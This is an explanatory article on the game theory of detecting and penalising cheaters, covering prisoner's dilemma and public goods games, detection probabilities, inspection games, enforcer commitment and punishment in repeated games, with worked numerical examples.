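# Detecting and penalising cheaters: when penalties larger than the gain from defection sustain cooperation

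## Cheating, penalties and the games used to study them

Many living things give something up to cooperate. Fishers limit their catch so that a stock can recover, and some soil bacteria release molecules that gather iron for any cell nearby. But a member of the group can take the benefits without contributing, which is called *cheating* or *defection*. A common proposal is that cooperation lasts when the group detects cheating and the cheater loses somewhat more than it gained. Researchers can state this proposal exactly using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

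Biologists and researchers who study people define cheating differently. In biology, *The evolution of manipulative cheating* (Liu, West and colleagues, 2022) describes a social cheat as typically an individual that does less of a cooperative behaviour, or none of it, and still exploits the cooperation of others. This definition can apply to bacteria, which have no social norms. Research on people usually also requires that the cheat break a rule intentionally. For instance, *Validity of an Instrument to Detect Cheating Confirmed by the Elicited Emotional Reactions* defines cheating as the deliberate violation of a social norm for personal benefit. Under both definitions, a cheat takes a benefit without contributing its share, and the simplest games require only that.

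### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the best-known of these games in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later named it the prisoner's dilemma, by restating its payoffs as prison sentences. Two players choose independently whether to cooperate or defect. Four letters stand for the payoffs, and the numbers here are a common choice:

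- T = 5 goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- R = 3 goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P = 1 goes to each player when both defect.
- S = 0 goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting brings more either way, so two self-interested players finish with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own.

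The *gain from defection* is what a player gets by cheating minus what it would have got by cooperating, if the other player's move stayed the same. In this game the gain is T − R, or 2, against a cooperator and P − S, or 1, against another cheater. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), which sets out the ordinary game before the quantum version, treats the two as separate dilemmas, with T − R measuring the temptation to exploit a cooperator and P − S measuring the risk of cooperating alone.

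Suppose an outside authority takes a penalty from every player who cheats and never from a cooperator. Both of the cheater's payoffs then fall by the amount of the penalty.

| Penalty | Cheating against a cooperator (cooperating brings 3) | Cheating against a cheater (cooperating brings 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | Both cheat and get 1 each |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Both cheat and get 0.5 each |
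| 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Cooperators and cheaters coexist, averaging 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Both cooperate and get 3 each |

A penalty above 2 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Since any such penalty also exceeds 1, cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does. The authority then collects nothing, because nobody cheats. A penalty of 0.5 leaves both players worse off than no penalty, because they both still cheat and each loses 0.5.

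With a penalty of 1.5, cheating is still the better choice against a cooperator but not against another cheater, so each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, or a snowdrift game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes evolutionary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which members of a population play one another repeatedly and those with higher payoffs reproduce faster. In such a population, with random pairing and a penalty of 1.5, cheaters spread while they are rare and decline once they are common. The two types do equally well when each makes up half the population. The average payoff is then 1.5, which is more than the 1 that everyone gets without a penalty but half of what full cooperation would bring. *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009), which examines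 how changes in payoffs can lead a population out of the dilemma, also finds that cooperators and cheaters coexist when the game becomes a snowdrift game.

The effect of the same penalty also depends on the payoffs. If T is lowered to 4 and P raised to 2, the gain from defection is 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a cheater. A penalty of 1.5 then makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual cheating remains one too, because a player who cooperates alone still does worse than by cheating. This is a stag hunt, in which the outcome depends on the starting point. With these numbers, cooperation spreads if more than half the population already cooperates and otherwise dies out. *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports the same dependence on history, with sudden jumps to full cooperation once chance fluctuations push the share of cooperators past the threshold.

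The phrase "a penalty larger than the gain" is ambiguous. A penalty above T − R is enough to protect existing cooperation from a single cheater. To start cooperation among cheaters, the penalty must also exceed P − S.

The American political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, illustrates the dilemma with two herders who share a meadow. If both limit their animals, each earns 10. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. If both overgraze, they earn nothing. Each herder therefore gains 1 by overgrazing, whatever the other does. The next game adds a central authority that always fines overgrazers 2. A lone overgrazer would then earn 9, so both herders limit their animals and earn 10.

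The fine is twice the gain, but any fine above 1 would work. In game theory, deterrence requires only the *minimal deterrent penalty*, the smallest one that outweighs the gain. This penalty doesn't depend on the harm done. If one herder overgrazes alone, he gains 1 and his neighbour loses 11, yet a fine of 2 is enough to prevent it. These results assume that every cheater is caught. If only some are, the penalty has to be larger. They also assume that the players meet only once, whereas players who expect to meet again can penalise each other by withdrawing cooperation.

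### The public goods game

Most cooperative arrangements have more than two members. Researchers usually study these with a public goods game, in which each member decides how much to put into a common pot, and everyone receives an equal share of the multiplied total. The economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four, gave each member 20 tokens a round, and paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in the pot. The online textbook CORE Econ uses the same figures for a classroom experiment: each token contributed produces 1.6 tokens, which the four members split equally. A member's income is therefore

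20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each member earns 32. If one member keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, that member earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, so the gain from defection is 12. A member who gives little or nothing and still shares the benefit is usually called a *free rider*. The three contributors fall to 24 each, and the group's total income drops from 128 to 116. If everyone reasons the way the free rider does, all four keep their tokens and each earns 20.

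Each token a player keeps is worth 1 to them, but would have returned only 0.4 to them from the pot, so keeping all 20 tokens gains them 20 × 0.6 = 12. This gain is the same whatever the others do. For example, a single contributor among three free riders earns 8, but would have earned 20 by contributing nothing. The public goods game therefore has one threshold instead of the two in the prisoner's dilemma above. If the penalty is certain, any amount above 12 makes contributing everything better than contributing nothing. A higher return from the pot would lower this threshold. At 0.7 per token, it would be 6.

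The penalty must also deter partial cheating. If an authority fined only members who contributed nothing, a member could contribute one token, avoid the fine of 13 and still gain 11.4. To prevent this, the fine must either rise by more than 0.6 for each token withheld or apply in full to any shortfall.

A cheater's gain can be measured against what it would have earned by contributing, or against what the other members of its group earn. A fine of 13 cuts the lone free rider's income to 31. That is less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing, so a member who cares only about its own income should contribute. But 31 is still more than the 24 that each contributor gets, and only a penalty above 20 would leave the free rider with less than the rest of its group. Natural selection within a group depends on the second comparison, because a type spreads there by outdoing its neighbours.

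Microbiologists have applied the distinction to *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather to form spores. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* defines a defector as a strain that makes fewer spores on its own than the normal strain does, and an exploiter as a strain that makes proportionally more spores in a mixture than alone. A defector is a cheater only if exploitation puts it ahead of the cooperators in the mixture. A defector that exploits its partners but still falls behind them is a cheater only in the looser sense.

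In *The Hired Gun Mechanism*, Andreoni and Gee (2011) describe an appointed enforcer who punishes only the member who withheld the most, by just enough that this member would rather have been the second-worst contributor. The penalty in tokens is the difference between the two largest amounts withheld, plus one. A lone free rider in the game above would face a penalty of 21, well over the gain of 12. If the two worst contributors had withheld 5 tokens and 4, the penalty would be 2. If all four members withhold the same amount, each faces a penalty of 1. Each member therefore has reason to withhold a little less than the next, and the only equilibrium is full contribution. The enforcer needs to watch only two people closely, and the penalties stay small as long as the members' contributions are close together.

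### Cheating is relative to an arrangement

Penalties can break up cooperation as well as sustain it, and cooperation that benefits the players may harm outsiders. In a cartel, for example, firms cooperate at their customers' expense. Suppose two firms agree to keep their prices high, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each earns 3 if both keep to the agreement, and a firm that undercuts the other earns 5. The cartel regards the undercutter as a cheat. If it can penalise undercutting by 3, the agreement holds, because a lone undercutter ends up with 2. If a competition authority then fines each firm 2.5 for keeping to the agreed price, a firm that does so earns at most 0.5. Undercutting becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does, and the cartel breaks up.

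Labour disputes have this character too. Fehr and Gächter mention workers on piece rates who punish colleagues for breaking the group's production quotas, and strikers who ostracise strike-breakers. They quote an account of the 1984 British miners' strike in which mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. The strikers saw these men as free riders on a common effort, but the employer had good reason to see them as cooperating. Evidence that a penalty holds an arrangement together therefore does not show that the arrangement deserves to last.

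### What to ask of the evidence

How far a real-world case supports the claim about penalties depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gain from cheating, how reliably cheating is detected, who bears the burden of enforcement, and whether the group is better off after all losses are counted.

Researchers often report a penalty without the gain it was meant to outweigh, but whether a fine of 100 is large or trivial depends on how much the cheater stood to gain. Detection can miss cheaters or penalise cooperators, and it tends to be harder in larger groups. According to Ostrom's summary of his work, the economist Mancur Olson left open whether groups of intermediate size would provide for themselves. He defined intermediate size by how noticeable each person's actions were, rather than by the number of members.

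The simplest models omit the cost of enforcement. *Reflections on the commons* points out that the herders' central authority costs nothing to create or run in the game, unlike any real authority. When members do the punishing themselves, each would rather leave the expense to someone else. Enforcement then becomes a public good that members can also cheat on, and those who cooperate but never punish are called *second-order free riders*.

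Enforcement is also worthwhile only if it costs less than the group gains from cooperating. In the four-member game, moving from no contributions to full contributions adds 48 tokens to the group's income, so a system of penalties that uses up more than 48 leaves the group poorer than if everyone had cheated. The same limit applies when Ostrom's herders hire their own enforcer. Each herder gains 10 from cooperation, so each should agree only if their share of the bill is below 10.

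Theory can show what follows from given payoffs, including when a penalty would backfire, but not whether real players face those payoffs. Ostrom criticised policy based on these games because analysts assumed the model's constraints were fixed in real life, when people who share a resource can often change their own rules.

Experimenters can vary the gain from cheating, the penalty or the chance of detection while holding the other two fixed, so experiments provide the best evidence of cause. Fehr and Gächter, for example, reshuffled some of their groups every round, so that a punisher could expect almost no later benefit from reforming a free rider. Such control requires an artificial setting, in which anonymous players interact for modest sums over a single afternoon.

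Field studies observe people with real stakes in institutions that have lasted for years, but the causes of cooperation are hard to separate. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers draw lots for named fishing sites and move along one site each day. Anyone who takes a good site out of turn will probably meet the fisher whose turn it is, who has good reason to object. Ostrom reports that infractions have been few and that the fishers have settled them easily at the local coffeehouse. The penalties seem to have been mild, but how much of the compliance they explain is unclear, because the rotation itself exposes cheats and gives everyone a fair turn at the best sites.

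## How large a penalty an outside enforcer needs

The fines in the previous games were certain, but real enforcers miss some cheats. Suppose an outside authority detects each act of cheating with probability p and then imposes a penalty f. The *expected penalty* is p × f, the average loss per act of cheating over many rounds. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction, which makes the expected punishment $100. If g is the gain from defection, a member who cares only about average income cooperates when

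p × f > g, or equivalently f > g/p.

The *deterrence condition* is that the penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught must exceed the gain from defecting. In the four-member public goods game, a free rider gains 12 tokens by keeping everything. If the authority catches one free rider in ten, the penalty must exceed 120 tokens.

That calculation assumes the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If the authority confiscates it, the cheater gains g with probability 1 − p and loses f with probability p, so the condition becomes f > g(1 − p)/p. With the same numbers, the penalty must exceed 108. The two thresholds differ by g because confiscation is a penalty of that size.

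| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed, if the cheater keeps the gain | Penalty must exceed, if the authority confiscates the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 0 |
| 90% | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 24 | 12 |
| 10% | 120 | 108 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 1,188 |

A penalty of 13 tokens, slightly more than the 12 gained by cheating, works only if the authority catches more than 92% of cheats. If the authority also confiscates the 12 tokens, catching more than 48% is enough, but a caught cheater then loses 25 tokens in all, about twice the gain.

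Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives when a state will comply with an arms control treaty. A state that breaks the treaty keeps the benefit only if inspectors miss the violation. If they find it, the state loses the benefit and suffers a sanction. When the benefit and the sanction are equal in size, the state complies only if inspectors would detect more than half of violations.

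### Penalties that fall on cooperators

Enforcers also make mistakes in the other direction. Let q be the chance that a cooperator suffers the penalty by mistake. Cooperating then costs q × f on average and cheating costs p × f, so only the difference between them deters:

(p − q) × f > g.

If the enforcer is as likely to penalise a cooperator as a cheat (q = p), both lose the same amount on average, so no penalty deters cheating. If it is more likely to penalise a cooperator (q > p), raising the penalty makes cheating more attractive.

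If the authority penalises half of all cheaters and one cooperator in ten, the penalty must exceed 30 tokens, compared with 24 if it never penalised cooperators. Each cooperator also loses about 3 tokens a round in wrongful penalties, which cuts the income from full cooperation from 32 to 29. If detection is poorer, and the authority penalises 10% of cheaters and 5% of cooperators, the penalty must exceed 240 and each cooperator loses about 12 tokens a round. This cancels the benefit of cooperating, leaving each player with 20 tokens, the same as if everyone cheated and there were no enforcement. In this game, unless somebody else benefits from the fines, enforcement is worthwhile only if a cheater is more than twice as likely as a cooperator to be penalised.

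An authority can usually catch more cheats by accepting weaker evidence, but it then also penalises more cooperators. Stigler observes that an agency could easily catch most guilty people if nothing limited how often it charged the innocent. He argues that wrongful convictions are not only unjust but also weaken deterrence, because they reduce what a person gains by obeying the law.

In *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, Rubinstein sees no way to avoid choosing between miscarriages of justice and weaker deterrence for crimes such as murder. But if people can commit an offence repeatedly, the authority can base penalties on their records. Suppose a check in each round flags half of cheats and one cooperator in ten, with independent errors. Over 20 rounds, a constant cheater collects about ten flags and a constant cooperator about two. If the authority penalises only members with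 six or more flags, it will penalise 98% of the constant cheaters and about 1% of the constant cooperators. A member who cheats only occasionally could still escape punishment.

### Becker's case for rare detection and heavy penalties

An enforcer can meet the deterrence condition with frequent detection and a modest penalty, or with rare detection and a severe one. The economist Gary Becker asked which is cheaper. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) adds up three losses to society: the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments themselves. Becker writes that a society that wanted only to deter could bring the chance of conviction close to 1 and set punishments above the offender's gain, but he objects to the expense of this policy.

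To see why, suppose checking one member of the public goods group costs 5 tokens. Checking everyone requires a fine above 12. Checking one member in ten at random cuts the cost to 0.5 per member but requires a fine above 120. Both policies deter members who care only about their average income, and since nobody cheats, nobody pays the larger fine. The authority can keep saving money by making checks rarer and fines heavier. For such *risk-neutral* offenders, Becker concludes that the best policy lowers the chance of conviction almost to zero and raises the punishment to match. He suggests that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders.

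The conclusion depends on how offenders regard risk. People who dislike risk would rather lose 12 tokens for certain than take a one in ten chance of losing 120, so rare, heavy fines deter them even better. People who like risk prefer the gamble, and raising the chance of conviction deters them more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. Becker cites studies of state data on seven serious crimes in the United States, which usually found that the chance of conviction had this larger effect. His theory then implies that offenders like risk, at least at the levels of punishment they faced, and that making detection as rare as possible is no longer the best policy. Becker infers this liking for risk from how crime rates varied, and the pattern would be the same if offenders discounted a severe but unlikely punishment for other reasons.

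Stigler objects that offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit. If a thief will lose a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Stigler calls the missing incentive *marginal deterrence*. To provide it, the expected penalty has to rise with the size of the offence by at least as much as the gain does. An authority that already imposes its harshest penalty for small offences cannot punish large ones more severely. It can still pursue serious offenders more persistently, as Stigler expects states to do, but it then loses some of the savings from detecting offences rarely.

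A cheater's wealth also limits the penalty. A lone free rider in the public goods game ends the round with 44 tokens, so an authority that can take only that round's income can't collect 120. Even if it takes all 44, it must catch more than 27% of free riders to deter them. When everyone cheats, each member has only 20 tokens to lose, and a member who contributed alone would earn 8. The authority must then catch more than 60% of free riders to make contributing the better choice, even if it takes everything they have. At detection rates between 27% and 60%, it can sustain cooperation when everyone already contributes, but can't start it when everyone cheats.

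Prison can punish people who have no money. But Becker notes that a fine transfers money from the offender to others, at little cost to society beyond collecting it, whereas imprisonment hurts the prisoner and requires guards, food and buildings. In a game where nobody cheats, no fines have to be imposed. Wherever some people still offend or courts convict the innocent, though, prison is a recurring expense, and the money saved on detection may be spent on it.

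Mistaken penalties do more harm as penalties grow. Suppose again that a check flags half of cheats and one in ten cooperators. If the authority checks everyone, a fine of just over 30 is enough to deter cheating, and each cooperator has a 10% chance of being wrongly fined. If the authority checks one member in ten, the fine must exceed 300, and that chance falls to 1%. Cooperators lose about 3 on average in both cases, but most people would find the small chance of a large fine worse, and few members of this group could pay it.

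### When the inspector also chooses

Becker's argument assumes that the authority sets a chance of detection and keeps to it. But inspections cost money, and an inspector who expects no cheating would rather not inspect. Game theorists model this problem as an *inspection game*, an approach that grew out of studies of arms control in the 1960s.

Suppose a member still gains 12 by cheating, and an inspection costs the enforcer 1 and always exposes a cheat. Cheating costs the enforcer 8 if it goes unnoticed and 3 if an inspection exposes it, so catching a cheat is worth 5. The fine is 120, and the enforcer doesn't keep it. If the enforcer always inspects, the member cooperates, which makes inspections a waste, so the enforcer stops. The member then cheats and the enforcer starts inspecting again, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

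The only equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, where each side chooses at random with set probabilities. Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two options, because a player who preferred one option would always take it. The member is indifferent when the expected fine equals the gain, so the enforcer inspects with probability g/f, which is 10%. The enforcer is indifferent when 5 times the cheating rate equals the inspection cost of 1, so the member cheats 20% of the time.

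The fine doesn't appear in the second calculation, so if a legislature raises it to 1,200, inspections fall to 1% and cheating stays at 20%. The political scientist George Tsebelis based an attack on the economic theory of crime on this result. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), he argues that Becker and others treated policing as if, like the chance of rain, it didn't depend on what people do, when in fact the police can relax if people obey the law. He calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island. By the same reasoning, rewarding people for obeying the law also reduces policing and leaves crime unchanged. To reduce cheating, a government has to change the enforcers' payoffs. In the example, doubling the value of catching a cheat from 5 to 10 halves the cheating rate to 10%.

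Tsebelis's empirical support is indirect. He cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which judged the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter. The evidence could also be weak if penalties do deter but their effect is hard to study. As he notes, legal systems may become stricter when crime rises, which would make harsh penalties appear alongside high crime rates.

Even in his model, the size of the fine matters at one threshold. If the fine is below 12, cheating is worthwhile even under constant inspection, so everyone cheats. Raising it from 11 to 13 cuts cheating from 100% to 20%, but raising it from 13 to 1,300 doesn't cut cheating any further. In this game, a penalty slightly above the gain reduces cheating as much as any penalty can, but doesn't eliminate it.

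Fines also affect which kind of cheating occurs. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen objected that Tsebelis allowed only two choices, to obey or to offend, and argued that penalties reduce crime when both sides can adjust their behaviour by degrees. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, examines the intermediate case of several distinct levels of compliance. He finds that small changes in fines do not change how often each offence occurs, as Tsebelis claimed, but that large changes can shift people to different offences.

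For example, suppose members of the public goods group can also withhold just 5 tokens, which gains them 3. Catching this shortfall is worth only 0.5 to the enforcer, less than the cost of an inspection. If the fine is 10 for withholding 5 tokens and 120 for withholding all 20, nobody contributes in full. About 89% of members withhold 5 tokens and 11% withhold all 20. If the legislature raises the smaller fine above 30, withholding 5 tokens is no longer profitable. The equilibrium returns to 80% full contributors and 20% free riders, and the average amount withheld falls from 6.7 tokens to 4.

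Tsebelis's result also requires that the enforcer gains nothing from the fine. Avenhaus analyses ticket inspections on public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In his equilibrium, the operator inspects with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and an inspection cost of 1.5, the operator checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% of them dodge. Doubling the fine halves both figures. The share of dodgers falls because each one caught brings the operator twice as much.

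Weissing and Ostrom (1991) likewise conclude that Tsebelis's claim holds in some cases and fails in others. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis replied to his critics with two more models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one with more than two strategies, and both gave his original result. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a 2016 working paper on tax evasion, objects to Tsebelis's claim on the ground that the two sides' payoffs are not independent.

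The models describe where behaviour eventually settles, but settling may take years. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty can reduce crime in the short run, before the police adjust. *A system dynamics model for a mixed-strategy game between police and driver* simulated the game on a computer and found that the equilibrium took a very long time to appear. It concluded that neither side should rely on the equilibrium when deciding what to do. Experimenters have also tested the game with people, and those results belong with the other laboratory evidence on central penalties.

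### Committing to inspect

An enforcer can avoid Tsebelis's result by fixing its inspection rate in advance and keeping to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves this for a general two-choice inspection game, building on work by Michael Maschler in 1966. The enforcer announces the same inspection probability as in the mixed equilibrium, or very slightly more, which is just over 10% with a fine of 120. Cheating now loses money on average, so the member always cooperates, though the enforcer still pays for inspections.

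The table shows the enforcer's average loss per member per round in the earlier example, with and without such a commitment.

| Fine | Inspection rate | Cheating without commitment | Enforcer's loss | Cheating with commitment | Enforcer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 13 | 92% | 20% | 1.6 | None | 0.92 |
| 120 | 10% | 20% | 1.6 | None | 0.10 |
| 1,200 | 1% | 20% | 1.6 | None | 0.01 |

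Raising the fine above 13 benefits the enforcer only if it can make a binding commitment, in which case a higher fine reduces the cost of full compliance, as Becker argued. Much of the disagreement between Becker and Tsebelis is therefore about whether enforcers can make such commitments.

Tsebelis claimed that his result would hold if the police moved first. He reasoned that if they inspected more often than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop offending and the police would then want to inspect less. This argument assumes that the police can change their inspection rate after choosing it, which a committed enforcer can't do.

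Inspections look wasteful once everyone complies. According to Avenhaus, Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. But inspectors who deterred every fare dodger would collect no fines. An enforcer judged by the fines it collects will be tempted to cut inspections, and passengers who expect the cut will start dodging fares.

Von Stengel describes making the promise believable with a "roulette wheel", a randomising device with a verifiable probability that decides when to inspect. An authority could also fix its inspection budget in advance or sign contracts with its inspectors. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) argues that this kind of leadership suits inspections naturally. A later version of the chapter, quoted in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012),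 explains that an inspector can openly announce a strategy and keep to it, while someone who plans to break the rules can't.

Commitment can also work when inspections produce false alarms. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, an inspector who can only choose whether to verify, with a fixed rate of false alarms, can't secure full compliance, because a state that always complied would give the inspector no reason to risk a false alarm. If the inspector always verifies and announces how suspicious a reading must be to raise the alarm, the state complies. The inspector does best by choosing the lowest false-alarm rate that makes violating the treaty unprofitable. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reach a similar result for inspections spread over time, under what they consider reasonable assumptions.

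Leshem and Tabbach show that an enforcer sometimes does better by waiting until an offence has occurred to decide how thoroughly to investigate, rather than committing in advance. In their model, catching an offender also undoes part of the harm, for instance by recovering stolen goods or making a polluter clean up a spill. Committing to one level of investigation for every case may lead the enforcer to spend too much on small ones. An enforcer who waits can match the investigation to the size of the offence, and offenders who expect this have a reason to keep their offences small. Waiting is better when the sanction is low, since a promise to investigate then deters little. Commitment is better when the cost of raising the detection rate grows slowly, because an enforcer who waits would then investigate a slightly smaller offence much less, and offenders could exploit that.

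## How partners punish by withdrawing cooperation

Partners who expect to meet again can punish a cheater without fines or an enforcer, by refusing to cooperate in later rounds. The penalty is the future cooperation that the cheater loses. Its size depends on the *discount factor*, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now, and the same payoff two rounds away is worth 8.1. The discount factor can also represent uncertainty about whether the relationship will continue. A player who values all rounds equally, but expects a 10% chance of the relationship ending after each round, makes the same choices as one whose discount factor is 0.9.

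The threat fails if both players know which round is the last. In that round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that this argument doesn't apply when there is no last round, and the results below assume there isn't one.

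### Permanent withdrawal

A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. With the usual payoffs (5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone), permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

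δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. The penalty is the total value of those losses at the time of cheating, which is 2δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. It equals the gain when δ is 0.5 and rises to 18, nine times the gain, when δ is 0.9.

Slow detection weakens the threat. If the partner notices only after k rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. A three-round delay therefore requires a discount factor of about 0.79, and a ten-round delay requires about 0.93. Unreliable detection also weakens the threat. If the partner notices each act of cheating with probability p, the expected loss is p × 2δ/(1 − δ). The discount factor must then be at least 0.67 if the partner notices half of all cheating, and at least 0.91 if it notices a tenth.

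Grim trigger is one way to prove the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) states the theorem as follows. If players are patient and see everything that happens, almost any feasible set of average payoffs can occur in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. In this prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

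The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium. So is an arrangement in which one player cheats every second round and the other always cooperates, if both are patient enough. The first player averages 4 per round and the second 1.5. The second accepts this because refusing would reduce its average to 1. The threat of withdrawing cooperation can therefore sustain an exploitative arrangement as well as a fair one.

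### The shortest sufficient withdrawal

Permanent withdrawal is often much harsher than deterrence requires. Suppose instead that both players defect for n rounds after any cheating and then return to cooperation. Each round of withdrawal costs the cheater 2, so the punishment deters when

2 × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ 2.

At a discount factor of 0.9, a cheater who gains 2 by defecting loses 1.8 from one round of withdrawn cooperation and 3.42 from two, so two rounds are enough to deter cheating. One round can never suffice with these payoffs, however patient the players, because the cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 later. Two rounds suffice at any discount factor above about 0.62, with a penalty less than twice the gain. Less patient players need longer punishments, lasting three rounds at a discount factor of 0.6 and forever at 0.5.

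### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous one. A cheater who wants to restore cooperation has to cooperate once while the partner defects. The cheater gets 0 instead of 3 in that round, and the partner gets 5, which compensates it for having been cheated. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cheater's discounted loss is 2.7, so a single round of retaliation deters cheating, although a single round of mutual defection did not. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation if the discount factor is at least two-thirds, which is stricter than grim trigger's requirement of 0.5.

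Tit-for-tat became famous through tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. He invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament and then a larger second one, whose entrants knew the results of the first. It never outscores its partner, but it earned the highest total because it cooperated with so many other programs. Grim trigger did poorly. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), which Axelrod wrote with the biologist William Hamilton, concludes that reciprocity can start in an asocial population, thrive among many other strategies and resist invasion once established. But a tournament's winner depends on which programs enter, so the victories don't show that tit-for-tat is best in general.

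Mistakes are a weakness of tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting. Their average payoff per round falls from 3 to 2.5. A further mistake can restore cooperation or leave them both defecting. Over a long enough period, even very rare mistakes bring the average down to 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing a coin.

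More forgiving strategies avoid these feuds, but too much forgiveness encourages cheating. A player using *tit-for-two-tats* retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner can cheat every second round without retaliation. A player using *generous tit-for-tat* forgives each defection with some fixed probability, which has the same effect on a cheater as imperfect detection. Retaliation reduces the cheater's payoff by 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.9, so it must follow at least 74% of defections to outweigh the gain of 2. The player can therefore forgive about one defection in four at random, which is usually enough to end an accidental feud within a few rounds.

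### When partners see only noisy signals

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study a cartel whose members, unlike the players discussed so far, can't see each other's moves. Each firm has agreed to limit its output but sees only the market price, which falls if another firm overproduces or if demand is weak. When the price drops below an agreed trigger price, all the firms return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

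A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit from a slight increase in output exactly balances the expected loss from the greater risk of a price war. No firm cheats, and every firm knows this. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, and the firms must go through with them. If they ignored low prices because nobody had cheated, overproducing would carry no penalty and they would all overproduce.

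Green and Porter give an example in which each week of collusion has a 2.5% chance of setting off a ten-week price war. The cartel has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them, although its members never break the agreement. In this model price wars keep the cartel going, whereas economists had usually read them as signs that a cartel was collapsing or a new competitor was entering, and some had argued that regulators need not intervene in such markets. The example's figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, but Green and Porter offer the railways only as presumptive evidence.

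The prisoner's dilemma shows how noise changes the best length of punishment. Suppose the players see only a shared warning sign, which appears with probability p after one of them cheats and with probability q when both cooperate. After each warning they defect for n rounds. This deters cheating when

(p − 2q) × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ 1.

An outside enforcer's penalties deter in proportion to p − q. When partners punish by withdrawing cooperation, q weakens deterrence in a second way, because false alarms also make the relationship less valuable and so leave a cheater with less to lose. The table compares two warning signs at a discount factor of 0.9. For each sign, the shorter withdrawal listed is the shortest that deters cheating.

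| Warning after cheating | Warning after cooperation | Length of withdrawal | Average payoff per round (discounted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5 rounds | 2.46 |
| 50% | 10% | Permanent | 2.05 |
| 20% | 1% | 10 rounds | 2.89 |
| 20% | 1% | Permanent | 2.83 |

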